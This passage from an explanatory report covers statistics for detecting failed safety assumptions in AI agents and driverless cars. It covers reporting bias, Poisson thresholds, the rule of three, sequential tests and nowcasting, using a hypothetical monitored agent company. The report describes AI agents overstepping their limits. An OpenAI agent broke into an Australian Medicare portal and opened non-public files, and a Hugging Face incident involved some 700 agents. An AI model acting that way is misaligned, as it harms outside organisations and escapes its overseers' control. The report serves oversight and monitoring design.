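| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Estimated share that were harmful | 60% | 33% | a little over half |

Judging by the estimates, each conversation had become safer, although total harm had grown. The database alone would make it seem that chatbots had become much more dangerous. Only 6 of its 12 entries for 2025 concerned individual people, and the others were safety tests and general articles.

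The estimates are rough. They apply figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every company's chatbots, and the researchers' own uncertainty model gives a weight of only 59% to the conclusion that harm per conversation fell while use grew. But no plausible error in them is large enough to make a handful of database entries a usable estimate of millions of conversations.

Dividing by usage removes the effect of growth but leaves *w* in place. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided incidents with automated vehicles by the miles companies had driven in California. The count was nearly flat and the rate per mile fell, though neither trend was statistically significant. Even a clear fall could mean either that the cars were safer or that journalists had lost interest in minor crashes. The incidents also came from several jurisdictions, not only California.

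Companies rarely report their own incidents. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the mandatory public filings of companies registered with the US securities regulator. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. For 67% of system failures, such as errors and security vulnerabilities, the filings covered the type of risk involved. They did so for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or democratic processes. The sample includes only incidents that had already become public, so companies probably report an even smaller share of all their incidents.

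Figures that companies publish voluntarily have another bias. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses numbers such as Anthropic's account bans, which go up when a company invests more in finding abuse. A rise in bans may reflect better detection rather than more abuse.

### What SB 53 and the EU rules cover

Legal reporting duties could make the record less dependent on the press, but the existing ones cover few events. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires only a handful of developers of the most advanced models to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and cases in which people lose control of a model. The law does not require the reports to be published. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow.

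The EU AI Act classifies systems by their use and models by their capability. Once the rules for "high-risk" systems apply, companies that provide or deploy them must report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" report to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has a mandate to combine or publish these reports, and Mengesha and colleagues object that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious.

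The duty to report also depends on the developer finding out about the incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated monitoring, concerns that employees escalate, user feedback, support tickets, and notices from regulators or the press among the ways the company may detect an incident. Most of these depend on people. Staff may also notice something without the people in charge learning how significant it is, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident.

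These laws would not give the agent company a metric. It probably falls outside SB 53, and most of its violations are too minor to count as serious incidents, so they could triple without any additional reports to an authority.

### Checking or replacing reports

A legal duty to report raises *w* if the penalty for ignoring it outweighs the burden of complying. IIHS expects companies to report qualifying crashes more completely than drivers do, because companies risk more by breaking the rules. But the American crash-reporting rules produced hundreds of redundant records and many trivial ones, and they don't require companies to report the miles they drive. Only Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive without a human driver, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

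Automatic capture removes the human decision about whether to report. A car can record every airbag deployment, and an agent service can record every deletion. This works for events a machine can recognise, as long as the logging is complete. Software often can't tell that a customer did not want a folder shared, so the company will still need people to report many violations.

Auditing a random sample avoids relying on who chooses to report. Hospital staff report only 10 to 20% of errors, according to Griffin and Resar (2009) in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*. They recommend that hospitals review 10 randomly chosen patient records every two weeks, and warn that such small samples vary widely. If a third of patients suffer harm, as in the three hospitals that Classen and colleagues studied, a sample of 10 will usually include 1 to 6 harmed patients. A year's 260 records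 give the rate to within about 6 percentage points.

Violations are too rare for the agent company to find them this way, but it could survey customers. In *Obscured by administrative data?*, researchers asked 2,000 randomly chosen hospital workers whether they had been injured at work in the past year and whether they had reported it. Such a survey measures *w* directly for the events that people noticed and remember. About a fifth of the workers did not respond, and people who distrust their employer may be less willing to answer. The survey also has to reach many customers who noticed a violation. If 50 noticed one and 5 of them reported it, the true reporting rate could be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

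Operators of AI incident databases can audit their entries too. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) recommends regular checks for misclassified and inconsistent reports. These checks make the existing entries more reliable but do not find missing incidents.

The company can also estimate *w* from violations it knows about from another source. If its monitor and reviewers confirm 60 violations over 20 weeks and customers complained about 6 of them, *w* is about 10%. Repeating this after every update could reveal a fall in reporting. However, if customers complained about only 3 of the next 60, the company could not be sure that reporting had halved, because 3 or fewer complaints would occur about one time in seven even if *w* were still 10%.

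Matching works best when the events are hard to overlook. In *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, researchers estimated the number of deaths at work in Norway from two overlapping registers and found no difference from the number they identified using four registers. Both the administrative registers and the insurance-based systems missed deaths. The agreement is good evidence for the method, but it does not rule out deaths missing from all four.

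An easier check is the ratio of harmless to harmful error reports. Griffin and Resar write that 90 to 95% of reported errors cause no harm, or 9 to 19 harmless reports for each harmful one. Suppose a hospital's ratio falls from 15 to 5 while the number of harmful reports stays the same. Either staff are reporting fewer harmless errors or errors have become more dangerous, and the hospital should investigate both possibilities.

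The ratio assumes that people report nearly all serious events, but the Canadian skin reactions contradict this. It also assumes that minor and serious events share causes, but at Texas City minor injuries had little to do with the risk of an explosion. A higher reporting threshold lowers the ratio even if safety and honesty don't change. And if the agent's customers grow equally tired of reporting minor and serious violations, both counts fall while the ratio stays the same.

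## Can counts of rare incidents show that an assumption has failed?

Even with complete logs and a stable monitor, the agent company's count of confirmed alerts rises and falls by chance. The company needs to know how often chance alone would produce seven alerts in a week before it can attribute such a week to the agent.

### False alarms and statistical power

Statisticians usually describe such counts with the Poisson distribution. It applies when events happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If the average is λ events a week, the probability of exactly *k* events in a week is

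P(*k*) = λ^*k* × e^(−λ) / *k*!

where e is about 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. At the assumed limit the company expects 3 confirmed alerts a week. The formula gives a 5% chance of a week with none, a 22% chance of exactly three, and a 3.4% chance of seven or more.

If the company raises its threshold from six alerts to seven, its weekly false-alarm probability, the chance of an alarm when the assumption still holds, is 3.4%. The test's statistical power is the chance of an alarm when the assumption has failed by a stated amount.

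| Violating events per week | Confirmed alerts expected | Chance of seven or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (the assumed limit) | 3 | 3.4% |
| 30 | 4.5 | 17% |
| 40 | 6 | 39% |
| 60 | 9 | 79% |

The metric detects a tripling of the incident rate well but a 50% rise poorly, so a company that reports the metric's statistical power has to say what size of increase that power is for. Counting over a longer period improves detection. If the company adds up four weeks of incidents and raises an alarm at 19, the false-alarm probability is about the same, at 3.7%, but the chance of detecting a doubling rises from 39% to 87%.

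### The rule of three

Suppose the safety case also covers a rarer and more serious event, and assumes that the agent deletes a customer's data without permission in at most 1 task in 10 million. At that limit, the agent's 2 million weekly tasks would include an average of one such deletion every five weeks. The monitor reads a quarter of the tasks and catches 60% of the violations it reads, which is equivalent to catching every violation in 300,000 tasks a week. The company would therefore expect to confirm 0.03 deletions a week, or about three every two years.

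Most weeks will therefore show nothing, and the company wants to know how many empty weeks it needs before they count as evidence. If the true rate is *p* and the monitor has effectively examined *n* tasks, the expected count is *n* × *p*. Putting *k* = 0 into the Poisson formula gives

P(0) = e^(−*n* × *p*)

The company wants this chance to be at most 5% when the agent is at or above its limit. That requires *n* × *p* to be at least −ln(0.05), or about 3, so *n* has to be about 3 divided by the limit, which is known as the rule of three. Here it gives 30 million tasks, which take the monitor 100 weeks.

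After 100 weeks without a confirmed deletion, the company could say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 million. But this requires the catch rate to stay at 60% and the agent to stay the same for nearly two years. After each model update, the earlier weeks may no longer count.

A safe agent can also fail this test. If it deletes data at half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of going 100 weeks without a confirmed deletion. For an 80% chance, its deletion rate would have to be about one-thirteenth of the permitted rate. If one deletion is confirmed, the company needs 158 weeks in total to support the same permitted rate, and with two it needs 210.

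The company could shorten the wait from 100 weeks to 25 by reading every log. It could also accept a lower confidence level. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that the automotive safety standard ISO 21448 uses 67% in an example. At that level the company would need only 37 weeks, but an agent exactly at its limit would pass a third of the time.

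The rule of three tests whether the deletion rate is within the limit. Detecting that the rate has exceeded the limit takes at least as long. If the rate is at the limit, the company expects 1.6 confirmed deletions a year, so raising an alarm at the first one would produce a false alarm in 79% of years. Waiting for five in a year reduces the false-alarm probability to 2%, but gives only about a 50% chance of detecting a tripling of the rate. For ordinary out-of-scope actions, the company has a 79% chance of detecting a tripling in one week.

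### How many miles for a driverless car?

The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The American road death rate they used was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to do this. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

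Allowing for some deaths makes the task much harder. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. They would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that driverless cars are 20% safer than people, if the cars really are. If the cars were only 5% safer, they would need 215 billion miles.

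Testing for more frequent outcomes takes much less driving. By the same rule of three, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would support the claim that the cars' rate of reported injuries is no higher than that of human drivers, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would support the same claim about reported crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars.

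Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, complains that the RAND paper leaves out two aerospace predecessors, by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini, which made the argument almost a quarter of a century earlier. Koopman, whom Ladkin quotes, calls the RAND paper dated and points to later work on the limits of such calculations. The arithmetic still holds, but the mileage has changed a great deal since 2016.

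### What driverless fleets have shown so far

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo's safety page gives a total of 271.3 million by June 2026. The company compares its crashes on city streets with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

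| Outcome, to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | Yes |
| Crashes with an airbag deployed | about 437 | about 80 | Yes |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | Yes |
| Head-on crashes with an airbag deployed | 13 | 9 | No |
| Secondary crashes with an airbag deployed | 30 | 19 | No |
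| Serious injury or death, Atlanta only | about 1.9 | 0 | No |

Waymo's cars had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Waymo puts the reduction at 95%, but a count of three is consistent with a true average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, which would make the reduction anything from 85% to 99%. In Atlanta, Waymo shows a reduction of 100%, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of also recording no serious crashes.

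Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to test deaths separately, so it counts them together with serious injuries. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths and uses a national death rate that includes motorways. Even cars half as deadly as human drivers would have only a 23% chance of driving 271 million miles without a death. Waymo also leaves motorways out of its comparison because it has driven few miles on them, and the cities where it operates get hardly any snow. Analysts similarly caution that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

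Waymo's own figures are the largest set, but other results are in the same direction. The IIHS study counted 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, where human drivers would have had about 200. It also found 81% fewer injury crashes. The result varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims, which don't rely on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, property-damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers and bodily-injury claims 92% lower. Waymo collaborated on that study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it isn't fully independent.

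*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files crash reports for automated driving systems. Because the other operators' mileage is missing, it compares the mix of crash types. This comparison can show that a fleet has relatively few crashes at junctions, but not whether the fleet crashes more or less often than people do.

A comparison can also be wrong because the expected count is wrong. Waymo points out that the average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 such crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet that counts each of its own cars in a crash has to compare itself with the second number. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares its rate of 1.67 incidents per million driverless miles with a national rate of about 2.1 crashes, which seems to mix the two units. It also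 has too few incidents to detect a modest change in its rate, which implies roughly 40 incidents over 23.4 million miles in four years. If the first two years and the last two had equal mileage, the rate would have had to fall by almost half between them for the change to be statistically significant.

All these studies test whether the cars are safer than human drivers. A safety case also needs to show whether the cars have become more dangerous than they were, and the same data are much less useful for that. Waymo now adds about 50 million miles a quarter, which at its current rate means about 0.6 serious crashes. If a software release tripled the rate, Waymo would expect about 1.7 in the next quarter and would have a one in five chance of seeing none. The cars would still have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so that comparison would hardly change. Injury crashes are frequent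 enough to reveal smaller increases. A 50% rise in their rate would have more than an 80% chance of crossing a threshold that has a 5% false-alarm probability.

Waymo mostly pools its miles across software releases because dividing them would reduce the statistical power of its analysis. That is reasonable for measuring its overall effect on road safety, but a long record of safe miles can hide a recent change.

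### Is this the incident the safety case allows?

Koopman and Kane's limit is one incident per 100 million kilometres. If the assumption holds exactly, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that together drive that distance in a year has a 63% chance of at least one incident and a 26% chance of two or more. One incident is therefore almost no evidence that the assumption has failed, which fits their warning about single incidents. Four or more would happen in only about 2% of such years, so they would be good evidence of failure.

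An investigator can't make this judgement from a single vehicle, which would need 1,000 years to drive the distance. The same incident means something different if it happens early. The chance of the fleet having its first one within 2 million kilometres was about 2%. The operator has to fix the period in advance, because starting the count shortly before a cluster of incidents and stopping shortly after it can make a normal year look alarming.

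*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) defines a safety indicator by a metric, a threshold and a specified amount of operation. For an aircraft that taxis by itself, the paper turns a target of one runway excursion per million taxi operations into an indicator that allows at most one excursion in a million operations. Turning a permitted rate directly into a permitted count makes no allowance for chance. An aircraft that meets the target exactly would exceed the limit in 26% of million-operation periods, and one with three times the target rate would stay within it in 20% of them.

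### Checking the count every week

The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of checks. At 3.4% a week, the agent company has an 83% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To reduce this to about 5%, it would have to raise the threshold from seven alerts to ten, which would lower its chance of detecting a tripling in a given week from 79% to 41%.

Repeated looks can also make a bad system appear good. Suppose a deletion occurs during the company's 100 weeks, and the company extends the test to 158 weeks, when a single deletion would still support the limit. Either test length is valid if chosen in advance. But if the company extends to 158 weeks only after failing at 100, an agent exactly at its limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. A further extension to 210 weeks raises this to 9.4%. Betschinske and colleagues explain that this is why a fixed-length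 test doesn't allow extensions.

Waymo's regular updates are repeated looks too. The reduction in serious crashes was 92% in the March 2026 update, 94% in the June 2026 update, and 95% in the data to the end of June. An effect this large is unlikely to result from the timing of the updates. The risk of a false finding is greater for small groups of crashes, since a company that compares many crash types in many cities will find some differences by chance. Waymo says it tests an outcome only after calculating that it has enough miles to detect a difference, which is a sensible precaution.

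Sequential methods allow for repeated looks from the start. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two specific hypotheses, for example that the agent company should expect 3 alerts a week or 6. After *n* weeks with *K* alerts in total, the data are

2^*K* × e^(−3*n*)

times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first. If the company accepts a 5% chance of either error, it concludes that the rate has doubled when this ratio reaches 19, and that it hasn't when the ratio falls to 1/19. Otherwise it keeps counting. After one week it needs at least 9 alerts to conclude that the rate has doubled, and after two weeks at least 13 in total. It can look every week without inflating either error.

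The guarantee depends on the choice of hypotheses. Betschinske and colleagues criticise a published proposal for testing driver-assistance systems because it compares an acceptable failure rate with a worse one, so a system only slightly worse than acceptable can pass too often. To avoid this, both hypotheses have to be at least as strict as the requirement. The test then seldom reduces the distance driven when there are no failures. With a 1% limit on wrongly passing a bad system, it can need less distance than the fixed test's minimum only if the developer accepts a chance of about 92% or more of failing a good system. Its advantage is that the developer doesn't have to start again after every failure.

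Wald's test ends with a decision, but the agent company has to keep monitoring. It can do so with a cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Each week the company adds that week's alerts to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, say 4. If the total falls below zero, the company resets it to zero. The company raises an alarm when the total reaches 4.

| Week | Confirmed alerts | Running total |
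|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 (alarm) |

No week reached the threshold of seven, but three high weeks in a row were enough to trigger the alarm. If the agent stays at its limit, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 39 weeks, compared with once in 30 for the simple threshold. It detects a doubling about as quickly, after 2.6 weeks on average rather than 2.5. The improvement is modest here because a doubling is easy to see within a few weeks. A higher alarm level would make false alarms rarer but detection slower.

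### When events come in clusters

All of this assumes that violating events are independent. This is often false for AI agents, because thousands of tasks can run on the same model with the same fault. The Hugging Face attack would count as some 700 violating events if counted by agent, but only one if counted by incident.

Suppose the agent company's violations come in groups of ten, perhaps because one badly configured customer account causes all ten. The assumed limit of 20 violating events a week would then be two groups. The company would still confirm three alerts a week on average, but the count would vary more from week to week.

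| Chance of seven or more confirmed alerts in a week | Independent events | Groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption holds | 3.4% | 11% |
| Violations triple | 79% | 68% |

Clustering makes false alarms three times as common and lowers the test's power. It also weakens the rule of three. If deletions came in groups of ten, an agent exactly at its limit would have a 20% chance of going 100 weeks without a confirmed deletion, instead of 5%. The company would need about 187 weeks without one to have 95% confidence.

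The company can check for clustering by dividing the variance of its weekly counts by their average. The result is about 1 for a Poisson distribution and would be about 2.4 in this example. A year of weekly counts is usually enough to distinguish the two. If the incidents are clustered, the company could use a distribution that allows for the extra variation, or count each group as one event. But if it counts groups, it won't notice when they get larger, and a fault that affects 100 customers is more serious than one that affects 10.

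### Counting lesser events instead

When the event that matters is too rare to measure directly, engineers usually count something more frequent that precedes it. Betschinske and colleagues describe this method for automatic emergency braking, where the danger is that a car brakes for no reason. Such false braking is rare, but the software often predicts a collision that isn't coming and then doesn't brake. The rate of false braking is the rate of false predictions multiplied by the share that lead to braking. If engineers know that share, they can set a limit on false predictions and test it much sooner than a limit on false braking.

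The agent company could do the same with deletions. Suppose 1 in 100 out-of-scope actions is a deletion. At 1 out-of-scope action per 100,000 tasks, that is the permitted rate of 1 deletion per 10 million. The company confirms three out-of-scope actions a week, a hundred times as many as deletions. As long as the share stays at 1 in 100, deletions triple when out-of-scope actions triple, and the company will probably notice the increase within a week or two rather than years.

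If an update raises the share of out-of-scope actions that are deletions from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20, deletions become five times as common, but the count of out-of-scope actions stays at three a week. To detect the change, the company has to measure the share, and if it does so by counting deletions, it again has too few events. It confirms about 156 out-of-scope actions in a year, and if two of them are deletions, the true share could still be as high as 4%. Counting out-of-scope actions instead of deletions therefore helps only if the company can learn the share some other way.

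For emergency braking, engineers have proposed estimating the share by running the current software on recordings from older vehicles. They would first need to show that the old recordings contain the same kinds of false prediction as new driving would. Betschinske and colleagues consider this an unsolved part of the method. If the kinds differ, the estimate may be biased, and testing more false predictions won't correct the bias.

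Waymo's figures show that the share of injury crashes that are serious can depend on the driver. In its human benchmark, about 6% of crashes with an injury involve a serious injury or death. That share predicts about 10 serious crashes among the roughly 183 injury crashes of Waymo's cars, but the cars had about 3. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Part of it may come from the data, since Waymo marks a crash as unknown if it can't get the police report in time. Predicting serious crashes from injury crashes made Waymo's cars look worse than they were. The same method would make a system look safer than it is if the system rarely makes small mistakes but sometimes makes very large ones.

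Denney and Pai use lesser events differently, to estimate how reliable each safety barrier on a taxiing aircraft is. The barriers include emergency braking and a backup for the vision system. They then use a model of how the barriers combine to calculate the chance of a runway excursion. In their invented example, the backup worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. The operator then relaxes the rule for when the backup takes over, and it fails on 4 of 10 occasions. Combining tests and operation lowers its estimated reliability to 30 in 42, or 71%. With an updated estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured, the calculated risk of an excursion rises by about half. When the operator also relaxes emergency braking, the risk becomes 15 times the original, although no aircraft has left the runway.

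An operator who counted only excursions would probably have learned nothing from this period. In operation the backup worked on only six of ten occasions, but that is a small sample. A backup that still worked 75% of the time would have about a 22% chance of failing at least four times in ten. Adding the 32 earlier tests to the sample blurs a real change, because they reflect the rule the operator has since relaxed. Denney and Pai note that their software doesn't yet carry the uncertainty in each estimate through to the final risk, so a factor of 15 looks more precise than the counts behind it.

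## How soon after an assumption fails does the metric move?

A count that is certain to cross its threshold eventually may still cross it too late. The lag is the time from the assumption's failure to the alarm, and someone still has to act after the alarm. The agent company can quantify how long each step takes.

### From the update to the rollback

Suppose an update goes live at midnight on a Monday and raises violating events from 20 to 60 a week, while the monitor works as before. Every Monday the company counts the alerts that reviewers confirmed in the past week and raises an alarm if there are seven or more. The times below are invented.

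| Stage | Time taken | Days since the update |
|---|---|---|
| The agent commits the first violation that the monitor will catch | 1 day | 1 |
| The log reaches the monitor overnight, and the monitor flags it | 1 day | 2 |
| A reviewer confirms the flag | 4 days | 6 |
| Reviewers confirm six more | 5 days | 11 |
| The company adds up the week's alerts | 3 days | 14 |
| Engineers find the cause and restore the old version | 7 days | 21 |

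The agent's first violation comes within about three hours. The monitor catches only 15% of violations, so the first one it will catch takes most of a day to occur. By the time the company restores the old version, the agent has committed 120 more violations than the safety case allows. There is also about a one in five chance that the second Monday's total stays below seven, which adds another week to the delay.

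A delay in logging or review can postpone the alarm by more than its own length, because the company counts only on Mondays. When logging and review take five days, the first Monday's total covers five days from before the update and only two after it, and has a 20% chance of reaching seven. If reviewers took one day instead of four, that chance would be 59%, so the three days saved would often bring the alarm forward by a week.

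Whether three weeks is fast enough depends on how long the company has before serious harm. If the extra violations are files that the agent read without permission, the company might decide that its customers can bear 200 of them. At 40 extra violations a week, the total would reach 200 in five weeks, so a metric that moves in three weeks is fast enough.

If 1 in 100 violations deletes customer data, then at 60 violations a week the first deletion comes after 12 days on average, before the alarm. The chance of at least one deletion within the three weeks is 83%, compared with 45% if the agent had stayed at its limit. To keep that chance below 10%, the company would have to act within about 30 hours of the update.

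### When analysis takes too long

The last stage in the table is the longest. Ratiu and colleagues list it among the weak points of their own argument for using SPIs. They note that nobody can guarantee the safety, development and operations teams enough time to respond before a loss, even if violations of leading indicators are collected and analysed. Engineers may also fail to find the cause soon enough, or precisely enough, to know what to change.

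One remedy is to act before the analysis is complete. For vehicles, Ratiu and colleagues describe restrictions that range from a lower speed to grounding the whole fleet, depending on how much the risk has risen. The agent company could remove the agent's deletion tool on the day of the alarm and look for the cause afterwards. For the most dangerous violations, that would cut the delay from 21 days to 14, though the first deletion would still tend to happen before then.

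Their proposed sign of trouble, new alarms that arrive before anyone has finished analysing the earlier ones, calls for immediate contingency measures. If the agent company's analysis took ten days, another Monday total would arrive during it. That total would have a 79% chance of reaching seven if violations were still tripled, and a 3.4% chance if the first alarm had been bad luck and the assumption still held. A second alarm is therefore about 23 times as likely if violations have tripled, and after one, the company would have little reason to wait for the root cause before acting.

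Whether analyses overlap depends on how carefully people close them. A team that dismisses each alarm as chance within two days may never have two open at once. OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the security alert of 27 June 2026, and another alert followed on 5 July. If they regarded the June alert as settled, a monitor for overlapping analyses would not have triggered.

### Why the latest weeks look quiet

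The company has to decide whether to count an alert in the week when reviewers confirmed it or the week when the agent acted. If it uses the confirmation week, it never has to revise a total, but each total mixes violations from different weeks. If it uses the week of the action, it can see when the trouble began, but the newest totals are incomplete because reviewers haven't reached all of the flags.

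Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases, since doctors and laboratories report cases days or weeks after people fall ill. Their correction, called nowcasting, estimates how many events have already happened but not yet reached the record. In its simplest form it is one division:

estimated final count = *n* / *F*(*d*)

Here *n* is the number of events from a given week that have been reported so far, and *F*(*d*) is the share of events that are normally reported within *d* days. Suppose the company's older records show that reviewers usually confirm 30% of a week's eventual alerts by the end of that week, 90% a week later and all of them after two weeks.

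| Week in which the agent acted | Alerts confirmed so far | Share usually confirmed by now | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks ago | 3 | 100% | 3 |
| Three weeks ago | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| Two weeks ago | 9 | 90% | 10 |
| Last week | 3 | 30% | 10 |

The corrected counts give no sign of a recovery, although the confirmed alerts alone suggest that the agent had a bad week and recovered. But the last estimate rests on three alerts, and the final total could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to about 26, so nowcasting can't settle whether the agent recovered.

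The company has to calculate *F* from weeks old enough to be complete. If it includes the last two weeks, it leaves out slow cases that haven't arrived yet, overestimates how fast its reviewers are, and corrects too little. The correction also assumes that delays stay the same, but the failure may lengthen them. An update that produces more violations may also produce more false flags, so reviewers might fall behind and confirm only 15% of a week's alerts by its end. If ten alerts would eventually be confirmed, the company would have one or two by then and would estimate a total of about five.

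### Eighty-eight days at the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, which Services Australia runs. The agent opened non-public files. The break-in happened on 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in Australia. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that the government released in November.

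| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The minister's staff tell the Prime Minister's office | 92 |

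No alarm went off in these 88 days. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing records of what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs. It therefore had the evidence from the start, and the first 54 days of delay happened because nobody had read it.

OpenAI knew throughout the next 29 days. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He said OpenAI had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. The agent company faces the same trade-off between acting on an alarm and waiting for the root cause.

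Services Australia accounted for the last five days of the delay. OpenAI had emailed a public address for security tips. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked this inbox once a day and that it tends to attract hoaxes. A weekend then passed before staff began to validate the report.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The delay also mattered because, according to OpenAI's email, the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. Anyone else who found the same flaw could presumably have used it during those 88 days. Services Australia might not have been able to close it sooner on its own. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine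 why government systems had failed to detect the breach. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

In November the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of its review of the incident. They include requiring AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. This could remove most of the 29-day reporting delay. It wouldn't shorten the 54 days before discovery unless the law also sets a standard for how quickly companies must check their agents' records.

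A July count of OpenAI's June incidents would also have been too low. By the October hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and it was still searching about 50 petabytes of data. Nowcasting could not have helped much, because a one-off search of old records has no usual delay from which to calculate *F*.

### Do leading indicators lead?

If counting violations is too slow, the company can look for a metric that moves earlier. Safety managers often assume that near misses and staff surveys do, and researchers have tested this assumption with records from many workplaces.

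The largest of these tests comes from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, used records that 24,910 American mines had to file between 2006 and 2017. They asked whether a mine's injuries and near misses in one year predicted a fatal event the next year, where a fatal event means a year in which at least one person died at the mine. There were 413. Near misses here are serious events that hurt nobody, such as roof falls and failures of hoisting equipment. The model was

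log-odds of a fatal event in year *t* = *B*₀ + *B*₁ × (incidents in year *t* − 1) + *B*₂ × log(hours worked in year *t*)

The models include hours worked because a mine where people work more has more chances of every kind of accident. A second set of models reversed the direction, using a fatal event to predict the number of incidents in the following year.

| Type of incident | Odds of a fatal event next year, for each extra incident | Incidents in the year after a fatal event |
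|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injuries | +13% (not significant) | +21% (not significant) |
| Injuries that cost working days | +2% | +8% (not significant) |
| Other reportable injuries | +4% | +12% (not significant) |
| Near misses | +3% | +67% |

Near misses predict fatal events, but only weakly. The mines' averages imply about 180,000 mine-years, of which roughly 1 in 430 had a fatal event. Ten extra near misses raise the odds of a fatal event the following year by about a third, from a little over two per 1,000 mines to about three. Hours worked predicted fatal events better than any type of incident did.

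Near misses were the only measure that both predicted later deaths and rose after them. Yorio and colleagues think that a death makes people more willing to report. That is plausible, but the data contain only reports, so the mines may also have become more dangerous. A rise in near misses may therefore be an effect of last year's death as well as a warning about next year.

The findings on injuries are less consistent. An earlier study of an overlapping sample, covering 2000 to 2012, found that disabling injuries predicted deaths and milder ones did not, the reverse of the later result. Near misses predicted deaths in both studies. Yorio and colleagues also cite research on commercial aviation in which more reported incidents went with fewer deaths, perhaps because airlines where people report freely are safer. They say a different time lag might change the direction of the result. Their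 own study used calendar years, so a fatal event could follow a near miss by a day or by almost two years. A manager can't tell from these results how much time there is to act.

Staff survey scores may move even earlier, because people notice neglect before anything breaks. In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) surveyed 7,728 employees at 62 sites of a multinational manufacturer that handles hazardous chemicals. The 2007 survey had 12 statements about process safety climate, meaning how employees perceive the company's process safety policies and practices. The researchers compared each site's average answers with the spills, fires and property damage recorded there in the year before and the year after the survey.

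Sites where employees agreed that routine housekeeping was good had fewer minor fires and explosions, with a correlation of −0.40 for the year before the survey and −0.44 for the year after. For prompt correction of safety problems, the correlations were −0.35 and −0.34. Payne and colleagues concluded that safety climate is about as good a leading indicator as a lagging one, and that it should be both, because employees remember past incidents and work in the conditions that cause later ones.

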